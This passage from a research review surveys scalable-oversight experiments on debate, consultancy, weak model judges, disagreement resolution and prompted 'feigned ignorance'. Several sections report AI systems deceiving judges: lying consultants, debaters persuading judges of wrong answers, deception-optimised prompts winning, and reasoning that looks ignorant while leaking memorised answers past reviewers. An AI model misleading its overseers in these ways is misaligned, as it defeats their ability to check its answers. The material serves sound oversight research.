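When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story much less than people did and often repeated quotations. As a consultant, it lied so badly that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%).

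Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by making the debaters more persuasive. Before each speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model, which like the judge hadn't seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates ran for three rounds. The judges were 21 people and several language models, of which GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

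| Judge accuracy | Debate | Consultancy | Question only | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | about 50% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (other readers) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Giving the model judge the story is a restoration test for facts. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% with only the question and 92.5% with the story, so the text was almost all it lacked. Its near-chance score without the text suggests that it didn't remember these stories, although they are in the public domain and were probably in its training data. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the two scores.

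Khan and colleagues entered 20 versions of four language models in a tournament to test what happens as debaters improve. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because extra persuasiveness helped the side defending the right answer more than the side defending the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. These results support the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the refutation can quote the story. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues caution that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

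Earlier experiments had selected persuasive arguments without changing the models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate by having it argue against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. The debate continued to the end from each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the model was never rewarded for being right.

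The debater was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model. The debater's only advantage was that it had read the story, which makes this one of the purest knowledge gaps in the literature. Training nearly doubled the amount of text the debater quoted. A consultant that Arnesen and colleagues trained in a similar way quoted less and repeated itself more, and its training did not make the judge more accurate.

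Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' prompts instead. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variants of the rest. They ran this process once to select for winning debates and once to select for helping the judge answer correctly. In 83% of conditions, the prompts selected for winning lost less accuracy on new questions than those selected for helping the judge.

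In one run, a prompt's tournament rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (r = 0.89), though the data included a family of deliberately inept prompts, which probably inflated the correlation. In another run, the deception prompts overtook the rationality prompts in the last two generations, and Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone. That seems right, since a debater that has learned to lie well can easily mislead a judge who doesn't have the text.

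### Why debate helped here and not with hurried readers

Parrish and colleagues used the same collection of stories and found no benefit from arguments. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their own results differed. Their debaters always had to expect another rebuttal, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't skim the story, so they depended on the debaters. The experiments also differed in other ways, and the evidence supports some of these explanations better than others.

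The number of turns probably isn't the main reason. Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals and saw no gain, Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as useful as two-turn ones. Questions from the judge don't seem to matter much either, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they took part in a debate or just read the transcript. An open-ended debate might still keep debaters honest because any claim could draw a reply, but these experiments compared only debates of fixed length and can't test that.

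Khan and colleagues' human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, so the debaters' skill does matter. But unskilled writers probably don't explain the earlier failure, because Parrish and colleagues hired professionals and rated their arguments highly.

Differences in incentives are harder to dismiss. Parrish and colleagues' writers earned five times as much for winning with a wrong answer as for winning with a right one, whereas Michael and colleagues' debaters were scored by the same rule whichever side they argued. The crowdworkers who served as judges in the first study also earned more by hurrying, while Michael and colleagues' judges were paid by the hour and had a leaderboard.

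Quote checking wasn't new. The writers in Parrish and colleagues' work had highlighted their snippets in the story itself, so the snippets were genuine and easy to read in context. Their readers, though hurried, could if anything check quotations more thoroughly than judges who never saw the story.

The most important difference between the experiments may be the baseline that debate was compared with. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had snippets and arguments with judges who had only the snippets, and both groups could search the story. The hidden-text experiments compared debate, which supplies quotations for both sides, with a judge who had no quotations or only one side's. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar but weaker pattern in people.

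So the results may not conflict. In both settings, well-chosen quotations helped and the arguments around them added little or nothing. Hiding the story made the quotations much more valuable, because the judge had no other source. A direct test would be to show the same finished debates to judges who have the story for a few minutes and to judges who never see it. The pilot for Parrish and colleagues' second study came close to this, since judges gave verdicts before and after they saw the story.

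### Finding evidence or judging it

A sceptic can therefore object that debate improves accuracy here by giving the judge evidence from the text, without making her any better at judging. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes a related objection to using a judge who answers alone as the baseline. That judge sees less information than one who reads a debate, so beating her doesn't show that the exchange of arguments helped.

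Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, which compared debate with three forms of consultancy, supports the objection. In ordinary consultancy, the judge heard one consultant and was right 68% of the time. When the judge rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the ratings, accuracy was 72%. When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, accuracy was 75%. Debate, where the two sides could respond to each other, reached 77%. So seven of the nine points between ordinary consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides without rebuttal. The other two might come from the debate-trained model's better speeches rather than its rebuttals.

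The errors in Khan and colleagues' experiment also had more to do with evidence than with reasoning. Of the debates that human judges got wrong, 67% involved poor quotations from the side defending the right answer, and only 2% involved an invalid inference by the judge. A method could do very well on QuALITY even if its judges could not follow a long proof.

But the search-engine comparison misses part of what an opponent does. Michael and colleagues' consultants revealed more of the story than their debaters did, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. The judge needed to see the passage that one side wanted to leave out, and in a debate the other side had a reason to show it. An honest search tool could find the same passage, but an overseer who doesn't trust the AI system can't assume that the system will search honestly for her.

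Defenders can also reply that real overseers will depend on evidence they can't gather themselves. Nobody can read all the data a model was trained on, or every file an AI agent opened during a week of work. Michael and colleagues find it promising that 3.5% of a story was enough to settle the average debate, because debate might then work for bodies of knowledge too large for any judge to study.

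This is a good reason to test retrieval, but it doesn't make the experiments evidence about a reasoning gap. A QuALITY judge who receives the decisive sentence usually just has to read it, whereas an overseer who receives the decisive page of a proof still has to follow the reasoning. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how their result would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

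### What a verified quotation guarantees

Khan and colleagues' software checked quotations for an exact match in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A match proves that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. For example, "I sold the ship" could be a genuine quotation from a character who is lying, and the judge would need the other debater to quote the character's later confession.

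When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations and left only arguments, the model judge became less accurate under both debate and consultancy, because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Without verified evidence, they point out, the dishonest debater could invent an alternative plot and the judge could not detect it. Some model judges believed unverified quotations even after the researchers had told them not to.

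Verified quotations therefore give the judge a trusted way to learn hidden facts, but many real questions can't be settled with them. An overseer can check a quotation from a contract or a log file in much the same way if she trusts the file. She can't do so when a model bases its answer on something it absorbed from millions of documents and can't trace to any of them. Michael and colleagues raise a similar problem with expert intuition and other knowledge built up from many examples, which a few short quotations may not justify. Some of this problem appeared even in QuALITY, where the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debates that Khan and colleagues examined.

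For debates in other fields, Khan and colleagues suggest other kinds of evidence, namely simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. In a debate about a program, the judge could see the output of a test. Each kind of evidence would need its own check that the debater hasn't tampered with the result, and the judge might need some expertise to interpret it. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues thought the combination of verified quotations and privileged access limited how fully QuALITY experiments could test the advantages that theory predicts for debate.

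### Gaps without hidden text

Khan and colleagues considered three regimes for debate experiments and tried all of them:

- *Information-asymmetric:* the debaters have information that the judge lacks, while the judge may be an equally capable model. This is the knowledge gap of the hidden-text experiments.
- *Capability-asymmetric:* the debaters are stronger models than the judge. The judge may know less, reason less well, or both.
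- *Symmetric:* debaters and judge are the same model with the same information. There is no gap to bridge, and the question is whether debate helps a model improve its own answers.

Debate helped only in the information-asymmetric regime. In the symmetric regime, GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself did worse than GPT-4 with simpler prompts on nine of ten benchmarks. In the capability-asymmetric regime, GPT-4's debates over questions from tests such as MMLU didn't help Claude 2 as a judge. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. Judges in these two regimes could also ignore the debate and answer from their own knowledge, which a judge who hasn't seen the story can't do.

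These failures are weaker evidence against debate than they look. The debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which meant many of the debates weren't real contests. On GPQA's difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case. The models also date from 2023, and Khan and colleagues recommended trying weaker judges again with the next generation of models.

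Sudhir and colleagues withheld a calculator, rather than a text, from their judge, GPT-4o-mini, and gave one to some of the debaters. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A judge without a calculator still has every fact needed to answer. There is only a time gap if the judge could do the sums by hand, and a reasoning gap if the judge would get them wrong even with more time.

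They also replaced judge accuracy with a measure of whether honesty pays. Suppose an AI system defends the true answer and the judge ends up giving that answer probability $p_T$. In a separate run, the system defends the false answer and the judge gives the false answer probability $p_F$. The *agent score difference* is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 and the system does better by telling the truth. A judge who believes whatever she hears gives both answers probability 1, so the difference is 0. The same judge would score high on plain accuracy if the system happened to be honest, even though she provides no oversight.

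Sudhir and colleagues report a score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. Again, adding turns made no significant difference.

The calculator probably had little to do with this. Sudhir and colleagues asked a model to write wrong answers containing conceptual mistakes, such as reading "4 more than last time" backwards, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic mistakes. A calculator wouldn't have helped the judge spot a misreading. The averages also combine debaters with and without calculators, and the judge was a smaller model than most of the debaters. We can therefore learn little about missing tools from the experiment, but it is modest evidence that debate can help a judge who can see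 the whole problem.

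## Weaker language models as judges

A judge can have all the information in a problem and still pick the wrong answer. To study this kind of gap on a large scale, Kenton and colleagues used judge models less capable than the debaters, and ran debates, consultancies and direct answering on nine tasks with 128 questions each.

Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as both debater and consultant, writing four versions of each speech and submitting the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, as a comparison with no capability gap, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

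Three tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA. Five tasks hid nothing and covered exam questions, hard science, common misconceptions, logic puzzles, and a choice between two short programs written to solve a school mathematics problem. The ninth task added images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process, so it had no weaker judge.

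On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than answering alone. All four judges did best when they could read the text themselves. This was true even of Gemma 7B, the worst reader of the four, although the debaters were a much stronger model.

When nothing was hidden, debate helped much less:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
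|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the two judges in the middle are the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was only as strong as the debaters it judged. That's reasonable, but only one of the four results is positive, and its p-value of 0.037 is above the 0.0125 threshold that the usual correction for four comparisons would set. The two p-values also don't show that GPT-3.5 benefited more than Gemini 1.0 Pro. The safest reading is that debate gave these judges a small benefit or none.

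Debate beat consultancy on the tasks without hidden text. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed. On the tasks without hidden text or images, it chose the correct answer 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a consultant were about as easily convinced by a wrong answer as by a right one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

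### The same science questions with and without an explanation

The study uses two versions of GPQA, and comparing them is the closest it comes to a controlled contrast between a knowledge gap and a broader gap. In one version, debaters and judge see only the question and two answers. In the other, the debaters can also quote from the expert's explanation, which the judge doesn't see. Both versions use the same set of questions, so a judge answering alone faces the same problem in each.

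The explanation also changes what the debaters know, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro may not know the answer without it, and two debaters who don't understand a chemistry question can't do much to help a judge who doesn't either. Once they have the explanation, both debaters know which answer is right. If debate helps more in the version with the explanation, the reason could be that debate is good at passing on hidden facts, or that the debaters have become experts. A third version, in which the debaters read the explanation but can't quote it, would help to separate these two possibilities.

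The expert's explanation in GPQA also favours the honest debater, because it was written to justify the right answer. The dishonest debater has to argue for a wrong answer from a document that contradicts it, whereas a QuALITY story usually contains a sentence that seems to support the wrong answer. GPQA with its explanation is therefore probably an easier test of debate than a story hidden from the judge, even though the science is much harder.

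### A critic whose claims the judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer to a problem and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. The judge, a weaker model, read everything and said whether the answer was correct. The consultancy used for comparison had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison for debate here than in most earlier work.

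The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A computer can score both kinds of answer.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1*. If TP is the number of answers a judge correctly puts in a class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it wrongly leaves out, then

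$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the score for "correct" and the score for "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's own account of the experiments, also reports how often the judge did some of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The last two columns below give those rates.

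| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
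| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairings and had no measurable effect on two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, since a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

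The gain from debate depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original prompt had encouraged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct answers, and some of debate's apparent benefit came from consultancy doing badly under that prompt. The headline gains are measured against consultancy, where hearing a one-sided defence can make the judge more gullible. A judge that sees only the problem and the answer would be a stricter comparison.

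The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain why debate helped some judges and not others. The larger Qwen judge and the gpt-oss judge each solve 9 percentage points fewer problems than their debaters, but only the Qwen judge benefited from debate. Models are often better at checking answers than at finding them, but this doesn't explain the difference either, because it was true of the debater in all five pairings.

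Elasky and colleagues attribute success to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. They test the first condition by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with that of the judge when it sees only the problem and the answer. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairings, but in the other two the difference was within the noise, so the critic could add little to the judge's own assessment.

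In one of the programming tasks, the judge did check the critic's claim. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes such that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program rejected requests only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1, which is the sum when every other node hangs directly from the root. The judge derived this bound itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which the program would have accepted even though the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge then rejected the program.

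The judge in that example could do all the necessary reasoning once the critic had narrowed the question from a whole program to one small tree. This was a bit like the snippets that helped Parrish and colleagues' hurried readers, except that the judge still had to do some reasoning.

In a gpt-oss debate, the judge rejected an equally good objection from the critic with high confidence. The proposer's program gave the right result for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed at *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for *n* = 0, but the program had no such rule. It skipped its loop at *n* = 0 and printed 4, as anyone could find by tracing a few lines.

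This failure is hard to describe as a knowledge gap, a reasoning gap or a time gap. The judge had the code, and tracing a loop that never runs takes hardly any skill. Without a critic, the same judge did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts, so it was capable of it. With a critic in the transcript, that figure fell to 31%, apparently because the judge instead summarised what the two sides had said and decided which to believe. A human overseer can be careless in the same way when a colleague has already reviewed the work, and giving her more documents would not fix that.

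It's less clear whether debate needs both parts of the condition. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge also checked less. No pairing combined a much better critic with a judge that didn't check, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself. The three pairings where debate helped were also the most capable overall, so some broader difference could explain the result. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings. The *n* = 0 transcript is only one case, but it shows that a correct objection can be useless if the judge won't check it.

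Speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference to the verdict, at least with models that hadn't been trained to debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening speech agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts.

The method also depends on a link between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. In pilot debates about olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found models reaching correct final answers through steps that made no sense, even on problems published only months earlier. If a critic exposes such a step and the judge then rejects the final answer, the verdict is wrong even though the criticism is right.

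### Letting the consultants settle it

If weak judges are bad at deciding between two opposing experts, one alternative is to ask the experts to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two strong models that have given different answers look for the premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, they can keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

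The study used questions from GPQA and two other expert-level tests, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two consultants started with the correct answer. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both consultants' arguments, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's own first answer | 64.6% |

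Accuracy was 30 points higher after debate because the debates narrowed the judges' options to two, one of which was always right. A judge choosing between them at random would score 50%, and on average the debates did not help these judges do better than that. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialised knowledge in over a hundred subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored only 33% to 35% after debates because the wrong side persuaded it more often than the right side did.

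The averages hide a difference between the judges. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 64% and 69% after debates between the two pairs of consultants, while Gemma-3-4B scored 50% and 47%. Gemma-3-4B seems to have been too weak a judge to use a debate at all, as Gemma 7B was in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

Disagreement resolution helped most where the judge was weakest. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each test, but trailed debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger judges. The study suggests that stronger judges can learn something from watching experts argue. The comparison needs repeating because it used a single pair of consultants and the differences are small.

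A look at how the judges reached their verdicts makes the result less encouraging for oversight. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy is therefore roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx P(\text{both settle on the right answer}) + P(\text{still disagree}) \times q$$

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the consultants still disagree. If they disagree 4% of the time, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds two points. The protocol works well with weak judges because it hardly uses them.

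The consultants may still agree on the wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 began with the right answer on 63.6% of the disputed questions, but after it had talked to GPT-4o, the judges scored about 38%. Claude must therefore often have given up a correct answer during the discussion. The study assumes that consultants generally follow their instructions and reason in good faith. If the models might be dishonest, a judge who approves whatever they agree on provides little protection.

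### What a weaker model lacks

A smaller or older model knows less and reasons less well than a stronger one, and it is usually worse at following instructions too. Experimenters can easily mistake this last weakness for bad judgment, but a human overseer with a knowledge gap can still state her verdict. When Kenton and colleagues gave Gemma 7B six worked examples before each debate, it stopped giving usable answers on three of the nine tasks. It either failed to put its answer in the required format or wrote something incoherent, and they suspect that the longer text was the cause.

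Even a judge as capable as the debaters makes several kinds of mistakes, and it can appear to lack attention on one task and reasoning ability on another. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about common misconceptions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater exploited that. In two more debates, the honest debater argued poorly, and in another two the judge was steered towards only part of the question. One error was a failure of logic, and one question couldn't be settled without outside information. On the logic puzzles, nearly every error came from the judge's faulty logic.

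Weak judges may do poorly partly because they lack practice. Developers tune models to answer questions and seldom to weigh two sides of an argument. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this put their judges at a disadvantage in debates, and suggested training them. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes such an experiment on multiple-choice exam questions. The untrained GPT-3.5 judge did no better with debates than a "blind" judge that didn't see them, however strong the debaters were. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini judges trained on debates between copies of GPT-4o both scored about 6 percentage points higher than the blind judge.

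The blind judge makes this a useful restoration test because it trained on the same questions and correct answers, but without the debates. The 6 points therefore came from learning to use a debate, not from facts about the exam subjects learned in training. This makes a weak judge's failure before training poor evidence that the subject was too hard for it.

However, the benefit of training disappeared when the judges practised on debaters ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, presumably because the judges learned to ignore the debates, which were often bad. Prompting alone had failed on GPQA, which has too few questions to train a judge on.

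These results also give context for Khan and colleagues' failures with weaker judges. Dan Valentine, a member of the team, wrote that they had spent only a few weeks on debates without hidden text and hadn't trained any models.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the debater

A judge's ability to catch errors depends on which questions it gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose a strong model answers 90 out of 100 two-option questions correctly and a weaker judge answers 70 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will correctly answer about 7 of the 10 questions that the strong model gets wrong. That number falls to zero if the judge gets all 10 wrong too, even though its overall accuracy is still 70%.

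Models learn from similar text by similar methods, and some questions are hard for all of them, so we should expect their errors to overlap a good deal. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this. Their judges were worse at spotting a consultant's error when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it one. They think this is probably because the questions the consultant got wrong unprompted were harder than average. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random may therefore make oversight look easier than it is, because many of the assigned errors are on questions the judge could have answered alone.

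A judge may also prefer text written by its own family of models. Kenton and colleagues, who rated debaters by how often they won, speculate that this is why GPT-3.5 scored lower with both Gemini judges than its general ability would suggest. As a judge, GPT-3.5 was the only one in their study from a different company than the debater, and the only one that gained significantly from debate when nothing was hidden, though that may well be a coincidence. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, judge and debater came from the same family, so we can't tell from their experiment whether an unrelated judge would do better.

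People's errors are likely to overlap less with a strong model's errors than a weaker model's would. For example, Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic and correct it, whereas a smaller version of that model would probably have had the same trouble with arithmetic. Experiments that use weaker models as judges could therefore underestimate how well people would oversee a stronger model. They could also overestimate it, because related models may follow each other's explanations more easily than a person would. Researchers can find out which is the case only by giving people and models the same debates to judge.

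Burns and colleagues raised related doubts in their work on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model's labels train a strong one. They name two ways in which such experiments differ from humans supervising superhuman AI. One is that a future model, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, may easily predict what a human supervisor will say, including the supervisor's mistakes. It could then learn to reproduce those mistakes instead of giving its own better answer. Today's strong models are less likely to have learned how a particular small model goes wrong, so current experiments may understate this danger.

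The other difference is that today's models were trained on examples of people doing the tasks in these experiments well, such as solved exam questions and working programs. A weak supervisor may only need to bring out an ability the model has already learned from those examples. There are no such examples of superhuman work, so it might be much harder to get the answer from a strong model, even if the model has the knowledge in some sense.

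Both points were about training, but they also apply to debate. A debater that can predict a human judge's mistakes can exploit them, but it may not know what would fool a small model. An honest debater arguing about a school mathematics problem can draw on thousands of clear explanations that people have written, but it would have to invent its own explanation for a result that no person has understood.

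### Measuring the gap with one number

With so many differences bundled together, it's tempting to measure the whole gap at once. *Elo ratings*, which come from chess, do this by turning wins and losses into a single score for each player. In the version Kenton and colleagues used, a debater with rating $E_i$ beats one with rating $E_j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/500}}$$

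Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A debater rated 250 points lower than its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 500 points lower wins 9%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so its prediction is the same for two weak debaters as for two strong ones that are equally far apart.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversees in four games, including debate. They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

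A single scale lets researchers make predictions. They can't run an experiment with a superhuman debater, but they can measure success at several smaller gaps, fit a curve and extend it. They can also ask how large each step in a chain of overseers can safely be. A list of separate gaps in chemistry, logic and attention offers no obvious way to do either.

Like the capability number κ, the scale leaves out what an overseer lacks, and Kenton and colleagues' own ratings show that this can matter. On tasks with a hidden text, debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy barely changed with them, probably because the judge could rely on what it already knew. The ratings also depended on the judge. Gemma 7B did relatively better as a debater when Gemini 1.0 Pro was judging than when Gemini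 1.5 Pro was.

A single rating can also hide whether debaters do better when they defend the right answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore rated each debater twice, once for debates in which it defended the right answer and once for those in which it defended the wrong one. All five debaters were rated higher when defending the right answer. If this advantage grew as debaters improved, that would be a good sign for debate with superhuman models. The advantage seemed to grow slightly on the hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on tasks where the judge and debaters saw the same material.

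An Elo curve is most reliable when models improve at all skills together, as successive generations from one developer often do. It is less useful for deciding how to help a particular overseer.

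## Strong models told to act as if they did not know

Replacing a strong judge with a smaller model reduces knowledge, reasoning ability and reliability together. An instruction could in principle remove only knowledge. To imitate the reviewer at the online shop who never saw the specification, a researcher could tell the best available model to judge the refund program as if it had never heard of the bank's retries. If the model complied, it would have a pure knowledge gap, because it would lose one fact and keep all its reasoning ability. The method needs no human participants or second model. It also makes the restoration test easy, because the researcher can restore the fact by deleting the instruction.

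Telling the model to think like a child might similarly create a reasoning gap. Some researchers also use prompts to give judges false beliefs, which is a different handicap from not knowing. These methods work only if the model really stops using the relevant knowledge or skill.

A model is in a state of *true ignorance* if it never had the knowledge, for example because an event happened after its training data ended. Feigned ignorance is a good substitute only if the model behaves the same way in both states. Knowledge has leaked if it still affects the model's answers despite the instruction.

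### Forecasting events that have already happened

Testing models as forecasters on questions about the future takes months, because the questions have to resolve first. Questions about past events, such as elections, already have answers, so testers could use them immediately if models could act as if they did not know those answers. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes and had to feign ignorance. The rest resolved after all the models' training data ended, so the models did not know the outcomes.

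Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the *Brier score*,

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to "yes", and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on questions about events they had seen and events they hadn't. It closed only 48% of the gap between their ordinary scores on seen events and their scores on unseen ones. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress, which would make the instruction least effective for the events a model knows best.

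Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the forecast made little difference. Three models trained to reason at length (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) leaked more than the other six. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the remaining gap between feigned and true ignorance was 0.097 for these three and 0.067 for the others. Yet slightly more of the three models' reasoning was free of references to later events (98.8%, compared with 98.2% for the others). A researcher who checked for leaks by reading the reasoning would have passed nearly everything from both groups.

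A few leaks were easy to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning rewards models both for following instructions in their reasoning and for reaching correct answers, so they learn to write reasoning that looks ignorant but still ends at the answer they memorized. That's plausible, but three models is a small sample, and these three may have memorized more of the outcomes.

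Human forecasters did about as well on the later questions (0.243) as on the earlier ones (0.232), so the later questions probably weren't much harder. A natural experiment provides stronger evidence. Questions from the last three months of 2024 fell inside DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. On these questions DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that neither model had seen (0.23 against 0.21), so it wasn't the better forecaster in general. The two models differ in many ways, but it's hard to think of another difference that would help DeepSeek only in those months.

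### Forgetting a fact and forgetting its consequences

The instruction works better when a question asks directly for the forbidden fact. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their knowledge ended in an earlier year. When a question asked directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event affected the answer only indirectly, they did so 19.2% of the time. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic without mentioning it.

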